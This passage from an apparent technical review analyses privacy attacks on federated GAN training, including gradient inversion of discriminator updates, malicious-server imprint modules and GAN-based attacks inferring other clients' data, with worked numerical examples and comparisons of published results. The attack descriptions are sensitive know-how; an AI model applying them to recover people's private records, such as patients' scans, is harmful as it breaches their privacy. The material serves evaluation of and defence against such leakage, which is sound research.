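4. Compute how this distance changes with each number in x′ and y′, and adjust them to reduce it.
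5. Repeat from step 2 until the gradients match.

Ordinary training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the parameters, while this search keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the data.

In the one-neuron example, suppose the attacker knows that the sample is real and guesses x′ = (0.5, 0.5). This guess gives gradients of (−0.231, −0.231) for the weights and −0.463 for the bias. Their squared distance from the observed gradients is 0.024. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves the guess to (0.61, 0.40) and reduces the squared distance to 0.007. Further steps bring the guess closer to (0.8, 0.3).

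The fourth step takes the derivative of a gradient, so the network needs second derivatives. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the smooth sigmoid in the image classifier they attacked, and removed the strides that make its filters skip pixels. They used randomly initialised networks and ran up to 1,200 iterations per image. For text, they searched for the list of numbers that represents each word, then looked up the nearest real word.

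Batches are harder to reconstruct than single records because they have more unknowns. Eight small colour images contain 24,576 numbers. The gradient is also the same whatever order the records are in, so a batch of eight has 40,320 equally good solutions, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that these pull the search in different directions. They got fast and stable convergence by adjusting one record at a time instead of the whole batch. Their attack worked only for batches of up to eight images and resolutions of up to 64 × 64 pixels.

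Geiping and colleagues changed the objective so that it would work on trained networks:

minimise over x′: 1 − cos(∇W′, ∇W) + α · TV(x′)

The first part compares only the directions of the two gradients, on the reasoning that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the network already handles the record, while its direction carries information about the record's content. TV is the total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it favours smooth images, which suits photographs because their neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

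### Using a generator to narrow the search

Total variation is a weak constraint, because many smooth images look nothing like photographs. A pretrained generator is a much stronger one. The attacker searches for the noise z whose image G(z) would produce the observed gradient, instead of searching over pixels:

minimise over z: distance between the gradient for G(z) and the observed gradient

Every candidate is then an image that the generator can make, and there are far fewer numbers to find. Jeon and colleagues give the example of DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN whose noise input has 100 numbers, while a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072. For StyleGAN and 256 × 256 images, the count falls from 196,608 to 8,192.

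No generator can reproduce every possible image exactly, so after finding the best z, Jeon and colleagues hold it fixed and adjust the generator's parameters to fit the gradient more closely. They search for z first because the generator has many parameters, and adjusting them from the start would lose the benefit of the small search space.

*Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar search on gradients that clients have deliberately degraded, for example by adding noise. The attack applies an estimate of the client's defence to each candidate's gradient before comparing it with the gradient the client shared. The paper also tries search methods that don't use derivatives, because a complicated generator creates many local minima where the search can get stuck.

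The attacker needs a generator trained on data like the client's. *SoK*, a 2024 review of these attacks by Du, Hu and colleagues, classifies knowledge of the client's data distribution as a strong assumption, because clients don't have to disclose it. The review also found that the generator can add plausible but wrong details, such as a clock that shows the wrong time. *GUIDE* (2025) describes some newer attacks that use a diffusion model as the prior instead of a GAN.

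In a federated GAN, the strong assumption that an attacker has a generator for the clients' data holds by design, because training aims to produce one. The server has this generator whenever it trains generators or averages them. The generator is poor in the early rounds, but the server can store the messages from those rounds and attack them later with the finished generator. Jeon and colleagues showed that an attacker without a generator can learn one from the gradients of many rounds alone.

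All these attacks target classifiers or language models, so their consequences for federated GANs are inferred from the mathematics. Experiments on discriminators could give different results.

### What changes when the network is a discriminator

In classification, the attacker must also find the label, either by search or from the gradient of the last layer. Li and colleagues read it from the signs of that gradient, because for a single record only the true class has a negative δ. With a discriminator, the attacker already knows the label, because the only labels are "real" and "synthetic" and it wants the real records.

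A conditional GAN adds a class label, which *GS-WGAN* (Chen, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) feeds to both networks. If the one-neuron discriminator receives the class as two extra inputs, (1, 0) or (0, 1), with weights that start at zero, a real sample of the second class becomes (0.8, 0.3, 0, 1). The gradient for the weights is then (−0.333, −0.125, 0, −0.416), and dividing it by the bias gradient recovers both the sample and its class.

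Other discriminators look the class up in a table that holds one row of numbers per class, and only the rows for classes in the batch get a gradient. Zhu and colleagues describe the same leak for language models, where the gradient of the word table shows which words occurred in the training text. If the classes are diagnoses, the gradient could show which diagnoses a hospital's batch contained, even if the attacker can't recover any image.

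Synthetic samples partly hide this, because they have class labels too. Chen and colleagues draw these labels uniformly at random, so a large enough synthetic batch contributes to every row. An observer who knows the synthetic samples and their labels can subtract their contribution as before. After learning the class of a real record, the observer can use a conditional generator to produce images of that class, which narrows the search further.

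A Wasserstein critic gives unrestricted scores, so each real sample contributes −1 to the gradient for the last layer's bias and each synthetic sample contributes +1. With equal numbers of both, the bias gradient is zero, so an observer can't divide the weight gradient by it to recover the input. A one-neuron critic still leaks data, because its weight gradient contains the synthetic sample minus the real one, and an observer who knows the synthetic sample can solve for the real one.

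The gradient penalty usually used with such a critic complicates the attack. The penalty depends on how steeply the score changes with the input, so the critic's gradient contains second derivatives. For a one-neuron critic, the slope is w, so the observer can compute the penalty's contribution and subtract it. In a deeper critic, the contribution depends on x̂, a random point between a real and a synthetic sample, which the observer doesn't know. The contribution also doesn't have the form δ times input, so division generally doesn't recover the input.

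A search can still include the penalty in its simulated gradient. It then has to estimate where on the line x̂ lies, and it needs third derivatives because it differentiates a gradient that already contains second derivatives. The search would be slower and probably less stable, but still possible in principle.

The last difference may help the attacker. A classifier that has learned its training data well produces small errors and small gradients. In a GAN that trains successfully, the generator keeps improving and the discriminator's output stays near 1/2. On a real sample, δ is then about −0.5, so the discriminator's gradient may stay large until the end of training.

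### What each message exposes

#### Discriminator gradients

UFed-GAN's gradients come closest to the ideal case for an attacker, because no synthetic data are mixed in. The server also holds a generator trained on data from just the client that sent the gradients, and this generator produces each image from a noise vector of only 100 numbers.

The client also sends the value of the loss. If the batch contains a single record, the loss alone gives the discriminator's score. In the one-neuron example, a loss of 0.538 means D(x) = 0.584, so the server could work out δ and recover the record even without a bias term. With a larger batch, the loss is an average over its records and helps much less.

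Wijesinghe and colleagues conclude that UFed-GAN prevents privacy leakage, because their eavesdropper's copy of the generator, which started from different random weights, failed to learn the client's data. This result doesn't show whether the server, or the same eavesdropper, could recover images by matching the gradients.

When a batch mixes real and synthetic samples, how much its gradient exposes depends on who knows the synthetic ones. In PS-FedGAN, the server has a generator identical to the client's and receives the client's noise and labels, so it can reproduce the synthetic batch. Under full sharing, the client draws its own noise and doesn't send it. The server knows the client's starting generator, so it could search for the noise along with the real data, which adds 100 unknown numbers per synthetic image for a generator like DCGAN.

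#### Discriminator weights after one step or many

After one step of plain gradient descent, the change in a client's weights reveals its gradient. The Adam optimiser, which is common in GAN training, reveals less because it divides each parameter's step by a running measure of that parameter's gradient size. Its first step moves every parameter by almost exactly the learning rate, so the change shows only the sign of each gradient. In the one-neuron example, the three changes would be equal, and dividing the weight changes by the bias change would give (1, 1) instead of (0.8, 0.3). An attacker could still search for a record that gives the same signs, but would have much less information to match.

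After several steps, the change in the weights is the sum of gradients computed at different parameters. Du and colleagues analyse a one-neuron classifier without a bias. A single update determines its input, but further updates add terms that the attacker can't separate, so the attacker's solution moves further from the true input. If the neuron has a bias and the client trains repeatedly on a single record x, the attacker can still recover x exactly. Each step adds some multiple of x to the weights and the multiplier itself to the bias, so dividing the total change in the weights by the total change in the bias gives x, however many steps the client took.

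The mixing of different samples, rather than the number of steps, therefore hides a record in such a layer. A GAN client mixes in new synthetic samples at every step, which helps hide the record.

For deep networks, *AGIC* (2022) describes an attack that simulates the client's local training. The attacker guesses the records in every batch, runs all the local steps on them, compares the resulting weights with the ones it received, and adjusts the guesses. Du and colleagues found that knowing the batch size helps the attacker, but they say servers usually don't know it. In FedGAN, the protocol sets the synchronisation interval, so the server at least knows how many steps the client took.

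In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Hardy and colleagues, an FL-GAN client trained on 5,000 images between averagings, so an attacker would have to recover about 15 million unknown numbers. The client's discriminator has about 1.6 million parameters, so the message contains roughly one number for every ten unknowns, and the attacker can't determine the images from it alone.

With a generator that produces each image from 100 numbers, the 5,000 real and 5,000 synthetic images come to about 1 million unknowns, fewer than the parameters. Counting unknowns therefore no longer rules the attack out, but the attack is still impractical because the search would have to simulate 500 training steps for every adjustment.

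Clients reveal more about their data if they also upload their batch normalisation statistics. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance over the batch. Jeon and colleagues describe an attack that reconstructs images considerably better by favouring candidates whose means and variances match the reported ones. A server that averages everything in the discriminator may collect these statistics by accident.

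An MD-GAN client that receives another client's discriminator in a swap needs the earlier weights to compute how the discriminator changed. It knows them at the first swap if all clients start from the same weights, as Hardy and colleagues assume for simplicity. At later swaps, it would need help from the client that previously held the discriminator.

Anyone who holds a trained discriminator can use it to train a generator. In *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017), a participant in joint training does this with the shared classifier and produces images that resemble another participant's private data but are not actual records. Zhu and colleagues note that such attacks work only when all members of a class look similar, as with photographs of one person. A GAN's discriminator should work better than a classifier here, since it was trained to train a generator.

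#### Generator updates

Dividing one gradient by another doesn't recover a real record from the generator, because real data reach it only through the error feedback. In the earlier example with G(z) = w · z and z = 2, the feedback was −0.31 and the gradient for w was −0.62. If that generator also had a bias, the bias gradient would be −0.31, and the ratio would be 2. The observer would recover only the feedback, −0.31, and the noise, 2.

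For one sample and one step, a generator's update can therefore disclose as much as the feedback that an MD-GAN client sends. Larger batches and more local steps make that feedback harder to recover. If the client keeps its discriminator, as in *Federated Generative Privacy*, an attacker who wants to learn about the records has to infer both the discriminator that gave the feedback and the records that trained it. If the client uploads both networks, the discriminator is the more direct target, and the generator's update mainly gives the attacker a second update to match.

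This protection disappears when the generator takes real data as input, as in image-to-image models and FedGenSC. Image-to-image networks usually start with convolutional layers, so an attacker would need a search to recover a patient's scan. If FedGenSC's encoder starts with a table of words, an attacker could tell which words the client's text contained from the rows that change.

#### Error feedback

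For the one-neuron discriminator, the error feedback equals −D(x) · w. At the synthetic sample (0.2, 0.6), this is −0.495 · (0.5, −0.2) = (−0.248, 0.099). The client's real sample affects the feedback only through w, which it helped set in earlier steps, so dividing or matching gradients can't recover that sample from a single piece of feedback.

The server can instead use the feedback to reconstruct the discriminator. The feedback above gives the direction of w. Feedback on a second sample then determines the length of w and the bias, if the neuron scores the two samples differently. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) proves that a single query for the input gradient recovers a linear model. For a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons, about h log h queries are enough if each also returns the model's output. UA-GAN clients return both the score and its gradient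 for every sample, so each sample the server sends acts as such a query.

If the server could reconstruct a client's discriminator before and after a training step, the difference would approximate a discriminator gradient. In MD-GAN, the server generated the synthetic batch used in that step, so it could subtract that batch's contribution and try to invert the rest. But the discriminator keeps changing while the server collects feedback. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, with a batch of 10, the server receives 30,720 numbers per exchange and needs about 52 exchanges to receive as many numbers as the discriminator has parameters. By then the discriminator has trained on 52 more batches. With batches of 100, six exchanges are enough, but each gradient then mixes 100 real images. Clients also swap discriminators, so the server has to work out which discriminator went where.

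These obstacles make error feedback look much safer than a discriminator gradient, but this judgment comes from reasoning about the attacks, not from a measured comparison. *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* (2023) concludes that protecting the feedback is enough to protect a generator that never takes real data as input, and Chen and colleagues add their privacy noise to the feedback. The same noise would not protect a discriminator that a client shares with others.

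## How well do these attacks work in realistic training?

No published experiment appears to have tried gradient inversion on the discriminator updates of a federated GAN. "GAN inversion" is a different technique, which finds the noise from which a trained generator would produce a given image, as Huang, Hong and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient Inversion of Federated Diffusion Models*. Wijesinghe and colleagues tested PS-FedGAN against eavesdroppers who tried to rebuild a client's generator, not to match gradients. The nearest measurements come from an attack on federated diffusion models and from many attacks on federated image classifiers.

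### An attack on federated diffusion models

To train a diffusion model, a client mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε and trains the network to predict the noise:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step number t is drawn at random between 1 and 1,000. It sets the proportions, because ᾱ_t shrinks towards zero as t grows. The loss is the squared difference between ε and the network's prediction, and the client sends the gradient of this loss to the server.

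Huang and colleagues began with an easy case in which the server chooses ε and t, so the attacker knows both. Their attack, GIDM, first uses the finished diffusion model as a prior, searching for an input to that model whose output image would produce the observed gradient. It then adjusts the image's pixels directly to match the gradient more closely. For a bedroom photograph, the first phase took 5,000 iterations and the second took about 2,000.

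They attacked gradients of single 128 × 128 images of faces and bedrooms, and compared GIDM with two attacks on classifiers that they adapted to diffusion models. The table gives structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, and LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images and is 0 when the features match.

| Attack | Faces, SSIM | Faces, LPIPS | Bedrooms, SSIM | Bedrooms, LPIPS |
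|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted *Deep Leakage from Gradients* | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Adapted *Inverting Gradients* | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GIDM, first phase only | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| GIDM, both phases | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.003 |

The adapted attacks recovered little more than the colours. The first phase of GIDM produced a convincing image with the right outlines but some wrong details, such as the hair or background, and the second phase corrected most of them.

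Many of the other studies use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which puts the average squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale. At 20 dB the typical error is 10% of the range from black to white, and at 10 dB it is 32%. Huang and colleagues list PSNRs of 79 dB for faces and 90 dB for bedrooms, which look implausibly high beside those in other papers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the squared errors they report correspond to about 31 and 41 dB, which is still close to a perfect copy.

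In the harder case, the client draws the noise ε and the step t itself and keeps them private. A variant called GIDM+ searches for both along with the image. It represents t as a list of 1,000 scores and picks the highest, and it updates the noise only in alternate blocks of iterations to keep the search stable. On 32 × 32 images it reached an SSIM of 0.54 and an LPIPS of 0.14, against 0.25 and 0.32 for the better of the adapted attacks. It struggled at higher resolutions. The main obstacle was the noise, which contains as many unknown numbers as the image. When only t was unknown, the search was less smooth but still recovered a face.

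The published version, *GIDM* (2025), searches for the noise and step in both phases and reports nearly identical copies of images up to 128 × 128. It beat the adapted attacks even though those attacks received the true noise and step.

Some features of this attack would transfer to a federated GAN. With either a GAN or a diffusion model, the server ends up with a model that generates data like the clients' and can narrow the search. The search would take less computation with a GAN, which produces an image in one pass, while a diffusion model can need 1,000. A GAN also uses fewer private random values, about 100 for each synthetic image in a batch, compared with 49,152 for one 128 × 128 colour image in a diffusion model.

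Other features of the experiment would not carry over to GANs. Huang and colleagues inverted the gradient of one image after one training step, whereas a discriminator update mixes many real images with synthetic ones, often over hundreds of steps. A diffusion network also makes a prediction for every pixel, so its gradient reflects the error at each pixel, while a discriminator outputs a single score. Nobody has measured how much this difference matters. The experiment is good evidence that training a generative model does not in itself hide the training records, but weak evidence of how much a typical federated GAN leaks. It is most relevant to UFed-GAN, whose clients send the gradient on one real batch.

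### The case that the threat is overstated

For classifiers, Geiping and colleagues concluded in 2020 that averaging gradients over several images or several steps does not protect users. Du and colleagues tested this and found that a few local steps were enough to defeat the attacks. In their first experiment, the client trained repeatedly on the same four CIFAR-10 images. A search over pixels reached an LPIPS of 0.019 after one step and 0.123 after two, and Du and colleagues count anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. When the client trained on ten different small batches, the LPIPS was about 0.14. Knowing the batch size barely helped the attacker, although in principle it should.

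They also attacked single-step gradients from a ResNet-18 classifier, using batches of 1 to 100 images at resolutions from 32 × 32 to 512 × 512. The attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. Searching with a pretrained generator worked better on large images, but it failed on images unlike the generator's training data, such as cartoon guitars when the generator was trained on photographs. In a federated GAN, this limitation would mainly affect attacks on clients with unusual records that the generator has not learned to produce.

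Du and colleagues report that the attacks work only early in training. This finding may not apply to GANs, because a discriminator's gradients may stay large until the end of training.

Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, ran nine published attacks in a full simulation of federated training. In the basic setting, 100 clients held about 500 images each and trained for one epoch in batches of 10. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* produced unrecognisable images, and *Inverting Gradients* produced a few that were vaguely recognisable. *Inverting Gradients* produced only blocks of colour when each client had ten times as much data, and it also failed with larger batches or more local epochs. One attack did recover good images when each client had only about 50 images and the classifier was a small fully connected network.

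Zhu, Huang and Xie's most useful result for federated GANs concerns an attack that uses a pretrained generator to search for clients' training images. The attack's images became clearer when clients held more data or trained for more epochs, although both changes make the update less informative about any one image. The researchers suspect that the attack's images came mostly from the generator's own training data. A realistic image is therefore not evidence that an attacker has recovered a record, especially when the generator has learned from the victims' data.

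The study used the attack settings from the original papers and relied on visual inspection of the images to judge the results. It therefore shows that standard versions of these attacks fail, but does not rule out better ones.

### The case that better attacks still work

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, argue that earlier attacks failed because their search methods could not find an image whose gradient matched the observed one. They tested the common explanation for noisy reconstructions, that many different images produce nearly the same gradient, by adding random noise to real images and measuring how far the gradient moved. It moved by less than 0.1 even when the noise was twice their limit for calling two small images similar. The images recovered by an earlier attack had gradients 0.15 to 0.2 away from the true one, so that attack had not found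 a match.

The FedLeak attack changes the search in two ways. It compares only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, which carry most of the information. Before each move, it also computes a search direction slightly ahead of the current guess and blends it with the direction at the current guess, which damps moves that would overshoot. Running 10,000 iterations takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and 1,000 iterations recover most of the recognisable content.

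They simulated 100 clients training a ResNet10 classifier and attacked at six points between the start and round 10,000. The server followed the protocol and knew the batch size and learning rate, but had no data like the clients'. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 16, FedLeak reached 23.1 dB, compared with 11.3 dB for the best of three earlier attacks. With batches of 64 it still reached 19.8 dB. On medical images the results depended on the subject:

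| Batch size | Skin lesions | Lung and colon tissue |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.4 dB | 18.4 dB |
| 32 | 22.5 dB | 17.7 dB |
| 64 | 22.2 dB | 16.1 dB |

Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to the intricate structure of tissue, which is harder to reconstruct than a simple lesion. Two earlier attacks that search with a generator assume that the attacker knows what the clients' data look like, but they did much worse on the same data, between 9 and 15 dB, so a good generator evidently does not make up for a poor search.

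Adding local steps weakened FedLeak more gradually than it weakened the attacks that Du and colleagues tested. The table's LPIPS columns come from Du and colleagues, whose client reused the same four CIFAR-10 images. The PSNR column comes from Fan and colleagues, whose client used a new batch of 16 tissue images at each step. Lower LPIPS and higher PSNR mean better reconstructions.

| Local steps | Pixel search, LPIPS | Generator search, LPIPS | FedLeak, PSNR |
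|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 18.4 dB |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 16.7 dB |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 15.6 dB |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 | 14.3 dB |
| 12 | Not tested | Not tested | 13.6 dB |

After 12 training steps, or one epoch for a client with 200 images, three volunteers judged that 20.4% of FedLeak's reconstructions clearly showed the same thing as the original, compared with 0.35% for a generator-based attack.

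FedLeak also worked late in training. In the first round, it did somewhat better against a randomly initialised classifier (19.6 dB with batches of 32) than against one pretrained on photographs (17.7 dB). After several rounds, the starting weights made little difference.

### Why the two sides disagree

Both sides agree that larger batches and more local steps reduce leakage, but they define a successful attack differently. At 12 steps, FedLeak's average LPIPS was 0.34, far above the 0.1 at which Du and colleagues call an image unrecognisable, yet people recognised one reconstruction in five. The images and networks differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a poor average can include a minority of clear successes. One recognisable scan in five is a serious leak for a hospital, even if the typical reconstruction is useless.

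The learning rate probably also matters. Fan and colleagues used 0.0001, so the weights hardly move during 12 steps, and the client's update is close to a single gradient over all 192 images. Zhu, Huang and Xie mostly used 0.1. At that rate, later gradients come from a noticeably different network, and an attacker has to reconstruct how the weights changed over the steps. Neither study varied the learning rate enough to test this explanation.

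Even FedLeak has a limit. It failed against the summed updates of three clients, which together covered 576 images. This gives a rough idea of which federated GANs are most at risk, if discriminators leak about as much as classifiers do:

- UFed-GAN sends the gradient on one batch, and PS-FedGAN sends the discriminator after every step. Both are within the range where FedLeak recovers most images.
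- In the design by Ren and colleagues, clients take five discriminator steps between uploads. FedLeak's scores at four and eight steps suggest that some images would be recognisable.
- FedGAN with the shortest interval tested, K = 10, and batches of 64 mixes 640 real images into each upload, slightly more than the number that defeated FedLeak.
- A client in Hardy and colleagues' FL-GAN experiment trains on 5,000 images between uploads, far more than anyone has inverted without altering the model.

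Each discriminator step also adds synthetic images, which would make the attack harder than these comparisons suggest. Fan and colleagues found that deeper and wider classifiers leak more. With batches of 64, going from 10 to 34 layers raised FedLeak's score by 1.9 dB. Many GAN discriminators are small, so they should leak less of their clients' data.

### What later attacks have added

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Cracking Federated Privacy* that an attack's success can depend heavily on the classifier's starting weights. They ran the attack of Geiping and colleagues on CIFAR-10 images with the same ResNet-18 classifier and changed only how its weights were initialised. The average score was 37.9 dB with uniform random weights and 22.7 dB with normally distributed ones. The starting weights that were harder to attack produced gradients with more zeros, which give an attacker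 less to match.

Their own attack first aligns the direction of the whole gradient and of its non-zero entries, then refines the sizes of the individual values. Under the most difficult initialisations, it raised the score from 25.4 to 47.7 dB, which indicates a nearly perfect copy. Across batch sizes and local steps, however, they describe it only as competitive with the best existing attacks, so it removes one reason for failure without extending the attack to much longer local training. The zeros may be less of an obstacle in a GAN, since many discriminators use LeakyReLU.

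Other recent work improves the prior. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026), which uses a relative of diffusion models, reached 20.9 dB and an SSIM of 0.62 on CIFAR-10. Every attack it compared got worse as batches grew. *GUIDE* also adds denoising models to gradient inversion, and criticises an earlier diffusion-based attack for having been tested only on updates from a single image. The GIDM experiments on federated diffusion models also used only single-image updates.

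Researchers have also extended attacks to large batches, to text and to exploiting leakage that accumulates over many rounds, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026). Accumulated leakage could matter for GANs, which train for many rounds on the same records, but nobody has tested such an attack on a discriminator.

### A server that alters the model

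All the results so far assume an honest-but-curious server. In tests by Zhu, Huang and Xie, one attack, *Robbing the Fed*, kept working when they enlarged the clients' datasets, batches and number of epochs. It relies on a malicious server, which inserts an extra fully connected layer, called an imprint module, in front of the network.

Each neuron in the module responds only to images brighter than its threshold. Suppose a batch contains images with brightness 0.3 and 0.6, and two neurons have thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. Both images activate the first neuron, but only the brighter one activates the second. The server sets up the module so that an image contributes equally to the gradients of every neuron it activates. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's therefore leaves only the darker image's contribution, and dividing the weight part of that difference by the bias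 part recovers the image. The method fails if the brightness of two images falls between the same pair of thresholds.

With 100 neurons, Zhu, Huang and Xie recovered some images that closely resembled the originals, including some from a harder dataset with 200 classes. But the attack slowed ordinary learning. It failed when they put a simple convolutional network behind the module, probably because the module's large weights made the gradients explode.

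A server could try the same thing in any federated GAN where it sends clients a discriminator, as it does under full sharing and in UFed-GAN. The synthetic images would fall between thresholds just as the real ones do, so the server would recover both and could tell them apart by eye or by checking its generator. For 32 × 32 colour images, a module with 100 neurons and an output as large as the image needs about 614,000 weights. That is large next to the roughly 1.6 million parameters in Hardy and colleagues' CIFAR-10 discriminator, so a client that compared the model it received with the agreed design would notice the addition. An MD-GAN server could not do this because it never sends out a discriminator during training.

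Du and colleagues dismiss malicious servers as unrealistic because clients can detect them. *Hear No Evil* (2025) supports part of this, citing evidence that clients can spot known attacks by inspecting the model before training or the gradients afterwards. It also proposes a general detector that lets a client skip a suspicious round, but detection protects only clients that run these checks.

### Training a GAN against the other participants

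An attacker can also learn about a client's data without inverting any update. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj et al., 2017) describes how an ordinary client can do this while several parties train a shared classifier. *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024) and Zhu, Huang and Xie explain the attack as follows.

1. The attacker picks a class it has no data for, such as the digit 3.
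2. It trains a generator of its own until the shared classifier labels the generator's images as 3s.
3. It gives these images a wrong label, trains its copy of the classifier on them and uploads the result. The wrong label can be a class the attacker holds or an extra class added for fakes.
4. The averaged classifier is now worse at recognising 3s. The victim, who has real 3s, corrects it in the next round, and the correction adds detail about what real 3s look like.
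5. The attacker trains its generator against the corrected classifier, and the cycle repeats.

When Zhu, Huang and Xie reran the attack on MNIST with ten clients, it produced recognisable 3s after three rounds. With 100 clients, the images were worse but still readable. The attack failed on CIFAR-10, though they did not tune its settings. Sun, Chong and Ochiai (2021) report success with a similar attack on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in *Information Stealing in Federated Learning Systems Based on Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their clients held distinct classes, which makes this kind of attack easier. They measured the Euclidean distance between generated and real images, which can be small even for two different images of the same class.

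A later attack by Wang and colleagues, called mGAN-AI, runs on the server and targets one chosen client. Its discriminator is trained to tell real images from fake ones, identify the class, and decide whether an image came from the victim or from someone else. The third task pushes the generator towards the victim's own version of each class. The server doesn't have to interfere with training. *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that the attack requires access to each client's update in plain form and works only when data are mostly similar across clients.

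#### What a federated GAN already provides

Hitaj's attacker had to build a generator, turn a classifier into a discriminator, and trick the victim into revealing more. A federated GAN supplies all of this as part of the protocol. Under full sharing, every client receives a generator and a discriminator that was trained on every client's data. Clients also label the generator's images as fakes and correct the discriminator in each round, which creates the same pressure as the attacker's wrong labels. If the GAN is conditional, a client that has no scans of a disease can use the generator to produce some.

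The remaining difficulty is linking the output to one client. mGAN-AI does this, and so do some designs, such as PS-FedGAN and UFed-GAN, in which the server holds a separate generator for each client. Under any design, if only one hospital in a federation treats a certain disease, every generated scan of that disease reflects that hospital's patients.

An MD-GAN server could train a second generator on one client's feedback alone. The server may already send each client different samples, so the client would see nothing unusual. Discriminator swaps between clients would interfere with this. The attack follows from the protocol's design, but nobody appears to have tested it.

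#### A likeness of a class and a copy of a record

*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021) points out that the attacks by Hitaj and Wang recover generic representations of a class, or of one client's version of a class, rather than individual records, and that both require data from the same distribution as the victims'. *Subject Data Auditing* calls Wang's attack an exact reconstruction, but the method it describes generates images of a chosen class, which fits the first paper's description better.

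How much a typical image of a class reveals depends on the class. An attacker learns nothing new from a typical image of the digit 3. A typical chest scan with pneumonia reveals little about any patient, though it may show what equipment a hospital uses. If the class is one person, the typical image shows that person's face. A diagnosis shared by only two or three patients reveals more than a common one but less than a single person's class, because an average of so few scans may resemble each of them.

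Successful gradient inversion recovers a particular training image, including its background and defects. To show this for a federated GAN, an experiment would have to compare each reconstruction with the image the client used and with similar images it did not use. If the reconstruction is no closer to the client's image than to the others, the attacker has learned only what kind of image the generator was built to produce. This comparison matters more for GANs than for classifiers, because a good generator will return a plausible image of the right kind even when the gradient contains no usable information about the client's image.

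## Does withholding or encrypting part of the model protect clients?

A client can limit what others learn from its messages by keeping one network secret or by encrypting what it sends. PS-FedGAN keeps the generator secret and shares the discriminator, although only the discriminator trains on real data.

### Hiding the generator

In PS-FedGAN, the client and server initialize identical generators from a secret seed, and the client sends its discriminator, the noise and the labels after every training step. Wijesinghe and colleagues argue that an eavesdropper who intercepts all of this can imitate the client's data only by repeating the server's generator updates exactly, which requires the generator's architecture, its starting weights and every message. They also state, as a proposition, that a generator missing any of these cannot learn the client's distribution.

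The proof shows that the two matching generators stay equal and, under ideal conditions, reach the client's distribution. It doesn't show that a generator with different starting weights must fail to reach it, and ordinary GANs get similar results from many different starting weights. The eavesdropper is still at a disadvantage, because the client's discriminator learns to reject the bad images made by the client's generator, not those made by the eavesdropper's. The eavesdropper's generator can therefore settle on bad images that the discriminator never learned to reject. Training against many of the intercepted discriminators at once might overcome this, but Wijesinghe and colleagues did not try it.

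An experiment on MNIST tested the claim with two attackers who know the right architecture and all the starting parameters except those in the generator's first layer. One attacker starts with that layer's weights multiplied by a factor r just below 1, and the other starts with that layer's biases multiplied by r. Each attacker trains its generator on the intercepted messages while the client and server train theirs.

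In the test of the first attacker, three clients held the digits 0–1, 2–4 and 5–9. A classifier trained on real MNIST recognised the requested digit in at least 96% of the server's images. Its accuracy on the attacker's images was no better than random guessing, for example about 33% for the client with three digits. Wijesinghe and colleagues also compared the attacker's images with the server's and found a structural similarity of 0.020 to 0.025, where 1 means identical. The normalised squared error was 1.26 to 1.46, and by the usual definition an image with every pixel set to zero would score 1.

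The accuracy result is more informative than the similarity scores, which compare two generators' outputs rather than the attacker's images with the client's records. Two good generators could turn the same noise into different but equally realistic 3s and still score badly.

Wijesinghe and colleagues tried values of r up to 1 − 10⁻²¹ and report that the attacker does better as r approaches 1. Standard 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits, so the values closest to 1 would leave the weights unchanged, and those runs don't test an attacker with wrong weights.

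An eavesdropper is also the easiest observer to stop. The client and server could derive an encryption key from the secret seed they already share, and ordinary encryption would then hide the discriminator, noise and labels with almost no overhead.

Clients are harder to protect from the server than from eavesdroppers. The server has a working copy of every client's generator, although in the journal version Wijesinghe and colleagues describe a small stock of real data as its only advantage over eavesdroppers. In one test, each of ten clients held a single class and the server had no real data. A classifier trained only on the generators' images still reached 97% accuracy on MNIST, 92% on SVHN, 88% on Fashion-MNIST and 59% on CIFAR-10. This accuracy is the system's goal, but it also shows how much the server learns about each client.

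### Inverting successive discriminators

Neither attacker tries gradient inversion, although the difference between two successive discriminators is well suited to it. The server can subtract the synthetic batch's share of that difference. The eavesdropper has the noise and labels but not the generator, so it would have to reconstruct the synthetic images along with the real ones. With equal numbers of both, hiding the generator roughly doubles the number of images to recover. That makes the attack harder, but FedLeak, the strongest of the attacks on classifiers described earlier, recovered recognisable images from batches of 64.

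The algorithm allows several discriminator updates before each message, which could help the client by mixing more images into the difference. The Adam optimiser could also help by hiding the sizes of the gradients in a single update. But an eavesdropper who records every step can use earlier updates to estimate Adam's running averages, and each training record contributes to a new message in every epoch.

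### Can a noisy connection provide differential privacy?

Wijesinghe and colleagues also claim differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a client releases. They argue that a real connection rounds numbers or introduces errors, so the eavesdropper receives a noisy discriminator. If that discriminator is differentially private, any generator trained against it is too.

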